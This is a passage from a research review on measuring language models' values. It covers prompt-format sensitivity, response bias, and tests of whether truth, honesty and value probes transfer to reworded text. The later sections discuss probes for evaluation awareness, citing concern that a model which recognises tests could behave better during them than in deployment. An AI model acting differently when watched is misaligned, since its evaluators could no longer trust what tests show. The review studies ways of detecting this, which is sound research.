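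Large models also have this problem. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 survey questions to five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the direction of the answer scale, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift often exceeded 0.114, which is the standard deviation between the answers of people in different countries. A study comparing a model's values with those of various nations could therefore reach a different result if it listed the answers in the opposite order.

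One large discrepancy in the experiments by Shen and colleagues came entirely from the choice of which answer token to measure. Language models treat "A" and "A" with a leading space as different tokens, and some models, such as Bloomz, assign more probability to the version with the space. Switching between the two could produce a mismatch rate above 0.5 with the same prompt and the same model computation. Shen and colleagues counted both versions in their main experiments. Researchers can also avoid the problem by reading the answer from sampled text.

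They also checked whether the readouts predicted how models rate concrete actions. GPT-4-turbo wrote scenarios for each survey question, with one action for each of two opposing values. In a scenario about the importance of family, a spouse suggests taking in elderly parents, and the character either prepares a room or proposes a nearby assisted living facility. Most correlations between the readouts and the action ratings were only 0.1 to 0.3. The text readout reached about 0.4 in two Qwen models, but some weaker models had no significant correlation or a negative one. These figures average over all the prompt and label variants, so sensitivity to any single prompt is unlikely to be the main reason they are low. The actions may be poor indicators of the values, since someone who proposes assisted living could care deeply about family.

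### Multiple choice against open answers

A larger change of format removes the options altogether. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) used the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions, four levels of agreement and no neutral answer. Without an instruction to pick an option, three of the four GPT models tested never gave a valid answer. In a sample of invalid replies from all ten models in the study, 95 per cent stressed that the model could not express an opinion.

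GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B usually complied when pressed, so Röttger and colleagues gave them ten paraphrases of the opening question. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers of this kind on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 14.

The two models were then told to take a clear stance in open answers, such as blog posts. GPT-3.5 agreed with 19 propositions in most multiple-choice versions but disagreed with them in most open ones, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any proposition. Random instability would have produced changes in both directions, so the format seems to have shifted the answers systematically. Both models are now old, and the test concerns political opinions, which are narrower than values.

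In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2026) had language models give short and long answers to everyday dilemmas. In the short version, five models with fewer than 10 billion parameters chose between two actions, each linked to several of 301 values. Nair and Wang scored the values with TrueSkill, an algorithm for rating players in team games. The values behind the chosen action count as the winning team, and a value gets a high rating if it is repeatedly on the winning team with different values.

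In the long version, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those that reflected the values they preferred. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument. The score for a value v was

w(v) = −average of (position of the first argument for v / number of arguments)

so values that appeared early scored higher. Nair and Wang found only a weak correlation between the short and long scores. The length of the long answer mattered as well. Scores from 5 arguments agreed less with those from 10 or 20 than the latter two did with each other, and training the models to follow human preferences improved consistency only modestly.

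Some of this disagreement probably comes from the method. TrueSkill ratings and argument positions are different estimates, so they need not agree perfectly even for a model with fixed values. Long answers to the same dilemmas also varied when repeated, especially in OLMo, which limits how well they could match any other measure.

Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, made a closer comparison by using the same 5,144 situations in every format. Models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of responses in both orders, and wrote their own answers. Chetvergov and colleagues converted the results into profiles of Schwartz's ten values. Across 17 model configurations with complete data, these were the median rank correlations:

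| Formats compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 0.73 |
| Choices and free answers | 0.50 |
| Ratings and free answers | 0.43 |

Ratings and choices therefore agree fairly well with each other, but free text agrees less with either. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, preferred a different response in all eight of its pairwise comparisons, and wrote a free answer about legal options and safety. The lower correlations for free text also depend on the automatic scorer. One scorer detected no value in almost half of the free answers, while another detected several in nearly every answer. In a separate comparison, free answers and a standard 40-item questionnaire had a correlation of only 0.04, but the two differed in content as well as format.

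Chetvergov and colleagues also fitted linear probes to the models' activations, separately for each format. In instruction-tuned models, the predictions of probes at the last token of the prompt had a median rank correlation of 0.81 with the ratings but 0.25 with the value scores of the free-text answers. They then tested transfer between sets of situations, using activations from the models' answers. Probes for ratings and free-text answers did better than a shuffled baseline, and probes for choices did worse. They do not report a test of transfer between formats, which would show whether a probe detects something steadier than the answers.

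### Response bias

Stable results can also come from a stable bias. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models two-option scenarios about cultural values. The models kept roughly the same rank order across topics, roles, languages and sampling temperatures, even though score levels shifted by more than 20 per cent of the scale. However, the options always appeared in the same order. In 129 of the 141 items that a text-based check could classify, the option that raised the score came second. A model that tended to pick the second option would score high under every condition, and its rank would be stable for that reason alone. Didenko and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They found no substantial order effects in a pilot, but kept no record of the pilot's size.

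For evidence that such biases can dominate, they cite Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. That study gave 56 models questionnaires and tasks on personality and risk, not values, and compared the results with those of people. It describes each answer as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the trait and b is a tendency towards high or low numbers. The sign k is +1 for an item like "I worry about things" and −1 for a reversed item like "I keep my cool".

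On a scale from 1 to 5, an anxious respondent (θ = 4, b = 0) answers 4 to the first item and 2 to the second, which is reversed. A neutral respondent who prefers high numbers (θ = 3, b = 1) answers 4 to both. A questionnaire without reversed items cannot distinguish the two respondents.

When a questionnaire has both kinds of item, the share of variation due to bias is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between respondents' average answers to each kind. For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 among 20,993 people, a share of 9 per cent, and +0.68 among the models, a share of 84 per cent. Across five personality traits, bias accounted for 9 to 16 per cent of the variation between people and 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models.

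The bias also made models look consistent. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how closely answers to a questionnaire's items correlate, reached 0.85 to 0.96 on instruments with few or no reversed items. It fell to around zero on instruments with a balance of reversed and unreversed items. Reversing the answer scale for every item did not remove this pattern. Among open models, bias declined only weakly with size. Ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones but more biased than the average person.

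These percentages describe differences between models, so they do not reflect traits that all the models share. Meyer and colleagues also leave open whether the result extends to other domains. If it extends to values, a probe fitted to ratings from a questionnaire without reversed items could learn to detect a preference for high numbers, and it would probably pass any rewording test that kept the same scale.

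An item's wording can also reveal what it is meant to measure. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) rewrote 84 personality and value items to make their targets less obvious, while keeping the answer format and scoring. For personality, the share of variation in the answers explained by the target trait fell from 0.49 to 0.24, and it dropped in all eight models. For values, it fell from 0.53 to 0.43 and dropped in five of the eight models, which is weaker evidence. Some of the apparent structure in models' answers may therefore arise because the models recognise the topic of a question.

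### Can always choosing "A" express indifference?

Some format effects may carry information about preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that a model forced to choose between two outcomes may always answer "A", whichever is listed first, if it has no preference between them. GPT-4o did this when offered $3,000 or a car. In both orders, it chose the money when offered $10,000 and the car when offered $1,000.

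To correct for order effects, Mazeika and colleagues ask each question in both orders and average the results. If p₁ is the probability of choosing the car when it is option A, and p₂ the probability when it is option B, the estimate is (p₁ + p₂)/2. A model that always answers "A" gets (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, which is correct if it answers that way because it is indifferent. Across many models, utilities fitted to averaged choices predicted new choices much better than utilities fitted without averaging. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the preference rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated when they rephrased the question, changed the option labels or added typing errors.

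This account explains why order matters most in close comparisons and why a model can have a coherent ranking despite strong order effects. It also fits the finding that order effects become rarer in larger models, which tend to have stronger preferences. However, a constant bias towards "A" would produce the same pattern, because it would determine the answer in close comparisons but not where preferences are strong. Averaging would improve the predictions in that case too.

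The two explanations differ in what an average of 50 per cent means. Suppose a model mildly prefers the car and would choose it 62 per cent of the time without any order effect (log-odds of 0.5). If an order effect adds 5 log-odds towards "A", the model chooses the car 99.6 per cent of the time when it comes first and 1.1 per cent when it comes second. The average is 50.3 per cent, which almost completely hides the preference.

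Offering a neutral answer tests indifference more directly. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare saving lives in different countries, a topic on which Mazeika and colleagues had reported unequal valuations. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose "No preference" in every comparison. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, it ranked some countries above others. Khan and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders, so if GPT-4o had been indifferent and had chosen only by position, averaging would have given every country the same score. The experiment cannot show whether GPT-4o had slight leanings that the neutral option concealed or whether the forced scale created them.

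Averaging over two orders is also not enough for questions with more than two options. If a model always answers "A" to a four-option question, averaging over the original and reversed orders puts half the probability on "very important" and half on "not at all important", so the model appears to be split between the extremes. Indifference would be an even split across all four options. To produce that, every option has to appear in every position, which takes at least four versions of the question.

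Other effects do not fit the indifference account. When the models tested by Röttger and colleagues changed position between multiple choice and open answers, they always went from agreeing with a proposition to arguing against it. Meyer and colleagues found that many models favoured one end of a personality scale whether an item described a trait or its opposite, even though the scale had a neutral midpoint.

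## Transfer tests on reworded text

Most transfer tests on reworded text use probes for truth or honesty, and their results conflict.

### The procedure

A sound test has five steps.

1. Divide the items into a fitting set and a held-out set, keeping every version of an item on the same side.
2. Fit the probe to the original wording of the fitting set.
3. Freeze the probe, including its weights, layer, token position and any rescaling of the activations.
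4. Score the held-out items in their original wording.
5. Score paraphrases of the same held-out items, and compare.

Comparing a probe's score on paraphrases with its score on the same held-out items in their original wording separates the effect of rewording from the effect of new items. For example, if a probe has an AUROC of 0.95 on its fitting set, 0.84 on held-out items in the original wording, and 0.81 on paraphrases of those items, rewording lowers the AUROC by 0.03. Comparing the paraphrases with the fitting set would show a drop of 0.14, most of which arises because the items are new.

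Testing a probe on reworded versions of facts it was fitted on can hide damage from rewording. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, which applies truth probes to medical answers, reports results with and without such facts. The mean loss in performance was 0.053 when the reworded test items included facts from the fitting set, and 0.095 on held-out facts alone.

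### Making paraphrases and checking their meaning

Three common methods can be used to reword the survey question "How important is family in your life?" Word substitution keeps the grammar and might give "How significant is family in your life?" Restructuring keeps most of the words and might give "In your life, how important is family?" Back-translation translates the question into another language and back, which could produce "What importance does family have in your life?" It can change both the words and the grammar, but the tester has little control over how.

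Language models now write many of these paraphrases, and their mistakes can affect probing results. For the medical study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote 500 exam questions in four styles, each with one correct and one wrong answer. Unless the prompt included an example of a wrong answer that stayed wrong after rewriting, Sonnet silently corrected the errors, so answers labeled wrong were now right. Two models from other companies then checked the rewrites by answering yes-or-no questions about content, factual fidelity, style and fluency. At the same cutoff for fidelity, GPT-5 Nano rejected 120 of the 300 reworded wrong answers in the held-out set, while Grok 4.3 rejected one. Dropping the rejected items changed the mean loss by at most 0.0023.

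Rewriting can also introduce a difference in length between correct and wrong answers. Sonnet tended to make correct answers longer, so a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten text. A probe that relied on length would look robust to rewording, because the difference is present in every rewritten style. On the original exam answers, where word count barely predicts correctness (0.52), a newly fitted probe reached 0.653 on average, compared with 0.775 on the textbook-style rewrites. The probes therefore detect more than length, but length probably inflates the 0.775 figure.

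A reworded factual answer can be checked for truth, but a statement of opinion or value has no correct answer to check against, so someone has to judge whether the two versions mean the same. Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, made that judgement easier by limiting the rewrites to fixed grammatical changes. They started from 239 policy statements, such as one saying that event organisers should be able to request a vaccination certificate. A language model put each statement into the passive, split it into a form like "It is the vaccination certificate that organisers should be able to request", or replaced a verb with a phrase such as "make a request for". The researchers checked every result by hand, and only 122 statements had a valid version with the longer verb phrase.

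Even these rewrites may differ slightly in meaning. "It is the vaccination certificate that organisers should be able to request" suggests that they should not be able to request anything else, so a person could reasonably agree with it more or less strongly than with the original.

### A steep fall with an uncertain cause

The most severe failure under rewording comes from *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026). For each of five open models, Zolfaghari trained an "honest" variant on correct answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and a "dishonest" variant on plausible wrong answers. The training used LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. A logistic probe then distinguished the two variants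 by their activations, averaged over all the tokens of a text. The probe therefore detects the effects of this training, not whether a model values honesty.

Zolfaghari applied the probe to questions from MMLU, a benchmark of school and university subjects, and to paraphrases of 106 held-out TruthfulQA questions. These are the AUROC values:

| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Word substitution | Restructuring | Back-translation |
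|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B (mean of three runs) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

The lowest figure in the TruthfulQA column is 0.9997 before rounding. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends heavily on the surface phrasing of the questions. But a probe that depended on TruthfulQA's phrasing should do badly on chemistry and history questions, and in four of the five models the probe was almost perfect on them. It is hard to see why changing a few words in a familiar question would hurt the probe more than replacing the whole question.

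The drops are also suspiciously similar in size. Within each model, the three results lie within 0.02 of each other, even though word substitution usually changes a sentence less than back-translation does. This similarity is not conclusive by itself, because scores close to chance have little room to differ.

Zolfaghari reports no AUROC for the 106 held-out questions in their original wording, which could have shown whether rewording affected the probe's performance. The figures near 1 come from the main experiment, and the paraphrase test may have used different adapters. Zolfaghari had lost the original computing environment and warns that the LoRA settings may not match, but does not say whether the direction was refitted on the new adapters.

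A probe fitted to one pair of adapters might fail on another pair, whatever the wording, because each adapter seems to change the activations in its own way. In a separate control, Zolfaghari trained pairs of adapters on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe could tell the adapters in each pair apart with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Zolfaghari found that the direction separating the adapters was nearly perpendicular to the honesty direction, with average cosine similarities below 0.05, but a low cosine is weak evidence that two probes respond to different things.

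Scoring the 106 original questions with the same probe and adapters would show whether rewording caused the fall. An AUROC near 1 would confirm that it did, and one near 0.55 would show that it did not. Without this result, the study is poor evidence that paraphrasing breaks honesty probes.

### Changes of style in medical answers

The medical study did score its held-out facts in the original wording. It asked four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters whether an answer was medically correct, and applied a probe fitted only to textbook prose at the last token of the question. The examples below all come from one question, and each AUROC is an average over the four models on the same 100 held-out facts.

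| Style | Example | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | "What is the most frequently encountered etiology of right-sided heart failure?" | 0.775 |
| Patient | "My dad was told he has right-sided heart failure, what usually causes it?" | 0.728 |
| Colloquial | "ok so what actually causes right side heart failure lol" | 0.696 |
| Clinical note | "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" | 0.631 |

The mean loss is a little under 0.1, and a second set of rewrites by Gemini 3 Flash gave a similar figure. The study describes the truth direction as largely robust to style, but the best layer was chosen separately for each style using the test items, so the probe was not completely frozen. When one layer per model was chosen on textbook prose alone, the mean loss was 0.160, more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing.

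The choice of layer also affects how a change of style compares with a change of corpus (a different collection of exam questions). The layer stayed fixed in the corpus test, and the probe lost 0.12 on medical questions from MMLU and 0.21 on MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance exam questions. The study concludes that changing the corpus is more harmful than changing the style. With the layer fixed in both tests, this is true for MedMCQA but not for MMLU. The probe lost only 0.03 on unfamiliar medical specialties.

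The low AUROC on MedMCQA seems to come from the dataset's answers. Rewriting 100 of its short questions as longer case histories, without changing the answers, barely changed the AUROC (0.561 before, 0.559 after). When Sonnet rewrote the answers as well, the AUROC rose to 0.727. The study suggests that the cause may be the way exam authors devise wrong answers. The length clue could also contribute, because MedMCQA's own answers lack it and Sonnet's rewriting tends to add it.

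The probe's ranking of answers changed less across writing styles than the level of its scores did. For Llama-3-8B, the cutoff that best separated correct from wrong answers was 0.64 in textbook prose, 0.97 in the patient style, 1.00 in clinical notes and 0.04 in colloquial text. Applying the textbook cutoff to another style would misclassify many answers that the probe had ranked correctly.

Negation caused some of the worst errors. In one case, the probe gave a score of almost zero to the correct statement that the drug bromocriptine was "not likely to be the causative agent". Negation accounted for 7 of the 32 errors in the study's tally, which covered the most confident errors of a single model. This agrees with the failures on negated statements that Herrmann and Levinstein found, but it is not a controlled test of negation.

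Two changes to the fitting reduced the drop in performance across styles. A probe fitted to an equal mix of all four styles, with the same number of facts, gained 0.061 on average in the three non-textbook styles and lost at most 0.033 on textbook prose. A difference-of-means probe fitted to textbook prose alone scored 0.07 higher than the logistic probe on clinical notes. Some of the apparent fragility therefore comes from the probe rather than the model's representation.

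### Fitting a new probe to each wording

A frozen probe can fail on reworded text because the model's activations no longer contain the relevant information, or because the information now lies in another direction. Fitting a second probe to the reworded text helps distinguish these cases, because if the new probe succeeds, the information is still there.

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used only this second kind of test. They altered true and false statements from four datasets by adding typing errors or punctuation, reordering the words to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, negating the statements, or translating them into French and Spanish. For each altered dataset, they fitted and tested new truth probes on the activations of ten models. They also used perplexity to measure how unusual the altered text was.

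On the original statements of the simplest dataset, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. Performance fell as typing errors, punctuation and strange word order raised the perplexity of the statements. It fell about as steeply on questions that the model answered correctly as on the full set, so missing factual knowledge does not explain the decline. Translating the statements reduced performance more than their perplexity would predict. Probes were not consistently more robust in larger models, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama showed one of the steepest declines.

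These results count against truth probes more than a failed transfer would, because refitting the probes did not restore their performance. But Haller and colleagues tested rewordings such as Yoda-style speech, which few users write, and not ordinary paraphrases. They consider it hard to automatically generate paraphrases that preserve meaning and still make the text unusual. The medical study, which used more natural text, offers some support for their explanation. Its four styles had the same order by perplexity as by loss of AUROC, though four points are too few to establish a general relationship.

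By contrast, a non-linear probe fitted to negated statements did about as well as one fitted to the originals. Haller and colleagues infer that the earlier failures on negation came from the trained probes, not from the model's representations. If a value probe fails on "I would not give up security for adventure", it might therefore be worth adding negated sentences to the fitting set before concluding anything about the model.

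Another design varies the wording of the question but records the activations without it. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activation for a sentence on its own. They then asked the model a question about the sentence, such as whether it was true, and fitted a linear probe to predict the model's answer from the recorded activation. For truth, they compared the answer pairs True/False, Valid/Invalid and Yes/No. For language identification, they asked the question in English, Italian, Spanish and Chinese.

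The F1 scores here measure agreement between the probe and the model's own answers, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the truth probes scored 0.93 or 0.94 with all three answer pairs. The language probes scored 0.95 to 0.98, except for 0.90 with the Italian question. Results were less consistent in Gemma-2-2B. Its language probes scored 0.62 and 0.65 with the English and Chinese questions but 0.51 with the other two. Its truth probes varied considerably in early layers before converging in the middle ones.

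Valer and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each version of the question. The probes' similar scores show that a sentence's activation can predict the answers to several versions about equally well, but the probes may still point in different directions. To test transfer, the researchers would need to use the probe fitted to the True/False answers, without refitting it, to predict the Yes/No answers.

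### Value directions and topic words

None of these studies tested a frozen value probe on paraphrases of the same held-out items. The closest evidence is about how to keep a value direction from capturing the topic of its examples, and whether such a direction works on new kinds of text.

As described earlier, Jin and colleagues found that a direction for security could pick up words about computers and money, and they reduced this by matching contexts. The idea is easiest to see with an invented pair. "Maria checks both locks before she goes to bed" expresses security, and "Maria leaves the door open when she goes to bed" expresses its opposite. If contributions to an activation simply add up, the two activations are roughly

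h₊ = t + v + noise

h₋ = t − v + noise

where t comes from the shared topic and v from the value. Subtracting one from the other removes t and leaves 2v plus noise. If the security examples were about bank accounts and the opposing ones about hiking, the difference would also contain the gap between those topics. Jin and colleagues used logistic regression and not subtraction, but matching has a similar effect there, because a topic that appears equally in both classes cannot help to separate them.

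To produce the pairs, GPT-4o wrote 100 varied texts for each value, in the first or third person and as statements or questions. It then wrote a counterpart to each, in which the protagonist acted against the value while the setting and grammar stayed as similar as possible. GPT-4o was also prompted to justify the protagonist's behaviour instead of implying that it was wrong, because otherwise the direction could have separated approval from disapproval. Three people checked a sample of 200 texts and judged 95 to 99 per cent of them suitable.

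Matching the examples removes topic words but not words associated with the value itself. "Safe" and "secure" were frequent only in the positive examples, and "freely" and "unpredictability" only in the negative ones. A probe could learn these words and still appear to detect security. Restructuring a sentence keeps its words, so such a probe would probably pass that test, and word substitution would be a more revealing one. In their main experiments, Jin and colleagues used the directions for steering. Matched examples worked better than unmatched ones for this purpose, but that does not guarantee that a probe's score survives a paraphrase.

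Zhang and colleagues tested a larger change, from abstract descriptions of values to concrete stories and decisions. Their ten values include curiosity, equality, discipline and rest. For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 relevant and 400 irrelevant sentences, explained how it understood each one, and rated every token of the explanations for relevance from 0 to 6. Zhang and colleagues fitted linear probes to these ratings and chose the layer whose probe best predicted the ratings on held-out explanations. They used no stories or decisions to choose the layer, which makes this a stricter test of transfer than picking a new layer for each kind of text.

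They then applied the frozen probes to descriptions of events, some written by GPT-4o and others taken from sources such as Wikipedia and CNN. One describes children who find a hidden diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it, without using the word "curiosity". They also applied the probes to written reasoning about decisions, such as whether to search for treasure or go home. In all six models, texts about a value scored higher on that value's probe than on the other probes, whether the texts were abstract descriptions, events or decisions. Three other language models rated the event texts, and their ratings correlated well with the probe scores.

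This is the best evidence here that a value probe can detect more than the phrasing of its training text, but it concerns the values that texts express, not the model's own leanings. The results are also averages over different texts. A probe could score curiosity stories higher on average than stories about rest and still give two versions of the diary story very different scores. Only testing it on paraphrases of the same stories would reveal that problem.

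Steering, which adds a value direction to the activations, had more uneven effects. It changed the models' judgements of events and their decisions, but not their interpretation of abstract descriptions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values act as stable anchors. Another possible explanation is that steering has little room to change judgements of explicit descriptions, since a text that defines curiosity is plainly about curiosity. Zhang and colleagues left the most clear-cut events out of the steering tests for a similar reason.

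### Where a change of wording takes effect

If a paraphrase changes a model's stated opinion, researchers can trace where in the model the new wording affects the answer. Huang and colleagues did this for the policy statements described above, using two sizes each of the Gemma-3 and Qwen3 models. They included rewrites that preserve the meaning and two that reverse it, one by negation ("should not be able to") and one by an opposite ("should be unable to"). They sampled 30 answers per statement, each rating the model's agreement from 1 to 7.

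Rewrites that preserved the meaning typically moved Gemma-3-4B's ratings by 0.6 to 1.2 points, depending on the type of rewrite. Sampling the same prompt repeatedly moved them by only 0.2 to 0.4 points, and the ratings of two unrelated policies typically differed by a little over 2 points. The wording therefore affected the ratings less than the policy did, but its effect was by no means negligible.

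Huang and colleagues also counted flips, pairs in which the model's answer to the rewrite contradicted its answer to the original, such as agreeing with both a statement and its negation. Depending on the rewrite, the flip rate was 3.5 to 27.0 per cent in Gemma-3-4B and 0 to 19.0 per cent in the 12-billion-parameter version. This comparison makes the larger model look somewhat more consistent than it is, because the count includes only pairs in which the model gave a clear opinion both times, and the larger model gave a clear opinion in only slightly more than half of all cases.

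To locate the effect, they used activation patching. They ran the model on the original statement and saved an activation at the last token of the prompt. Then they ran it on the reworded statement, replaced the activation at the same layer and position with the saved one, and let the model finish. If d₀ is the distance between the answers to the two wordings before the replacement, and d₁ the distance that remains afterwards, the share of the effect removed is

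R = (d₀ − d₁) / d₀

The distance measures how far probability has to move along the seven-point scale. If rewording shifts every answer from 5 to 6, d₀ is 1. If the patch then brings three quarters of the answers back to 5, R is 0.75.

Patches in the middle-to-late layers restored the original answers best, especially when they replaced a layer's whole output. Some of this follows from the method, since the model computes its next token from the final layer's activation at the last position. Replacing that activation would restore the original answer completely, whatever the rewrite. The informative result is that patches already worked well before the final layer. Huang and colleagues patched only the last position, so their experiment cannot show where the model first processed the difference in wording or which earlier tokens carried it.

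Value probes, such as those of Gilg and colleagues, often use activations from a similar part of the model and the prompt, where the effect of the wording on the answer may already be present. A value probe might still miss this effect, because a patch replaces the entire activation while a probe uses a single direction. But fitting a probe to a model's choices favors a direction that captures whatever influences those choices, including wording.

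Researchers could check this by scoring each rewrite with a frozen preference probe and comparing changes in the probe's score with changes in the model's rating. If the two rise and fall together, the probe is little more stable than the model's answers. If only the ratings change, the steering test described earlier could help show whether the probe has found a steadier preference or is missing something.

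## Experiments that separate prompt format from content

Rewording a prompt usually leaves its layout unchanged, and a probe can rely on layout too instead of content. If every positive example in the fitting set is a multiple-choice question and every negative one is a chat message, a probe can classify them all correctly by detecting the answer options. Testing it on held-out examples would not reveal this, because they have the same two layouts.

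Researchers have studied this problem most closely in probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use (deployment). A model that recognises tests could behave better during them than in deployment. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used the difference in mean activations between testing and deployment contexts as its probe direction. It compared the probes with simple classifiers that used only prompt length or special tokens. These baselines don't cover other format clues that test questions tend to have, such as lettered options and a fixed template.

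A simple model shows how a probe can confuse layout with content. Suppose that each activation is

h = c v + f u + noise

where c is +1 for evaluation content and −1 for deployment content, f is +1 for a benchmark layout and −1 for a casual one, and v and u are the contributions of content and layout. In the usual fitting set c and f always match, so the class means differ by 2(v + u). A difference-of-means probe with w = v + u and a threshold of zero gives a deployment request in a benchmark layout the score

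(v + u)·(−v + u) = |u|² − |v|²

This is positive, and so counts as "evaluation", whenever layout affects the activation more than content does. If the fitting set has equal numbers of all four combinations, the layout terms cancel and the class means differ by 2v.

### Devbunova's 2×2 design

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, collected prompts for all four combinations.

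| | Evaluation content | Deployment content |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard benchmarks | ShareGPT requests rewritten as test questions |
| Casual format | Opening lines from MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about dialogues | Opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations |

Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, did the rewriting. Its instructions were to keep the user's task, add a structure such as four answer options, and avoid saying that the prompt was a test. Devbunova then fitted logistic probes to the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe learned from only two of the cells, benchmark questions and casual ShareGPT messages, with matched lengths. The paired probe learned from all four. These are the percentages of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation:

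| Probe | Benchmark evaluation | Casual evaluation | Casual deployment | Benchmark deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| Paired | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The standard probe followed the layout in all four cells, as the simple model predicts when u is larger than v. The figures come from layer 24, and other layers gave similar results. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote casual messages in an academic tone without changing their layout, the standard probe still classified almost none of them as evaluation, so it seems to detect the template rather than formal language.

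### What the paired probe may have learned

Devbunova concludes that paired fitting lets a probe learn the context itself. However, the test prompts were a random 20 per cent from the same four cells, so the paired probe was never tested on a format absent from its fitting set. In the simple model, a new format would add its own vector n to every activation, and the score would become v·(cv + n) = c|v|² + v·n. Balancing two formats removes the difference between those two, but it does not remove the v·n term that a new format adds.

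The paired probe could also have learned where the prompts came from. Both deployment cells began as ShareGPT requests, while the evaluation cells came from other datasets, so the probe could tell them apart by recognising the things people ask chatbots about. This is a realistic worry because *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers for malicious prompts, found that it is trivially easy to identify a prompt's dataset from a model's activations. It also found that the directions identifying a dataset partly overlap with those identifying malicious content.

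The proxy datasets make the results harder to interpret. A MuTual opening line, without the rest of its dialogue and its question, is ordinary conversation with little in it to reveal a test. The standard probe's 0 per cent may therefore be correct for that cell, and the paired probe's 100 per cent suggests that it is detecting MuTual. A user's request rewritten with four options does look like an exam question, so labelling it "evaluation" is an error only if the label depends on where the request came from.

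Devbunova also applied both probes to 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, and neither probe classified any of them as evaluation. Based on this result, Devbunova warns against using such probes as general safety monitors. The result is also evidence against the idea that the paired probe learned to recognise evaluation, although a harmful request on its own may contain few signs of being a test.

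The evidence that the standard probe relied on layout is therefore stronger than the evidence that the paired probe learned context. Both findings come from one model with 8 billion parameters. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used the same four cells to test the explicit judgements of many open models. The best AUROC on these cells was 0.622, and Gemma-2-9B scored 0.508, down from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts. Several models classified by format, so explicit judgements can have the same weakness as probes. However, this test relies on the same proxies as the probe experiment.

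A stricter test would leave a whole format or source out of training. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) cites earlier work which found that the AUROC of malicious-prompt classifiers is 8 to 16 points lower on an unseen dataset than on new examples from the training datasets.

### Crossing more than two formats

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, used the same task text in every framing to avoid differences in topic and source. Pairing each of six ways of announcing an evaluation with each of six ways of suggesting deployment gave 36 directions per model. Directions from the same pair of framings, computed on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions from different pairs. Random directions in spaces of this size would have a similarity close to 0, so the framings have something in common,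 but each also has a substantial effect of its own on the direction.

The choice of framing changed the conclusions as well as the geometry. Noël kept one evaluation framing for four Qwen2.5 models and varied only the deployment framing, which changed the correlation between the probe's score and model size from +0.94 to −0.82. Four models are very few for a correlation, but each framing's trend was similar on separate halves of the test items. Results from a single pair of formats, however precise, are therefore a poor basis for a general claim.

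Even when a probe is built from matched prompts, its test set can confound format with context. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built its probe from 16 pairs of prompts that shared a task and matched in style, length and topic. It then tested the probe on real conversations from WildChat and on three benchmarks. Those test sets differ in format as well as context, so a good score would not show which of the two the probe detects. Noël found a similar problem in a widely used test set that contrasts synthetic multiple-choice questions with real user requests. On that test set, directions with no information about evaluation still reproduced a substantial part of the published scores.

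### The same design for a value probe

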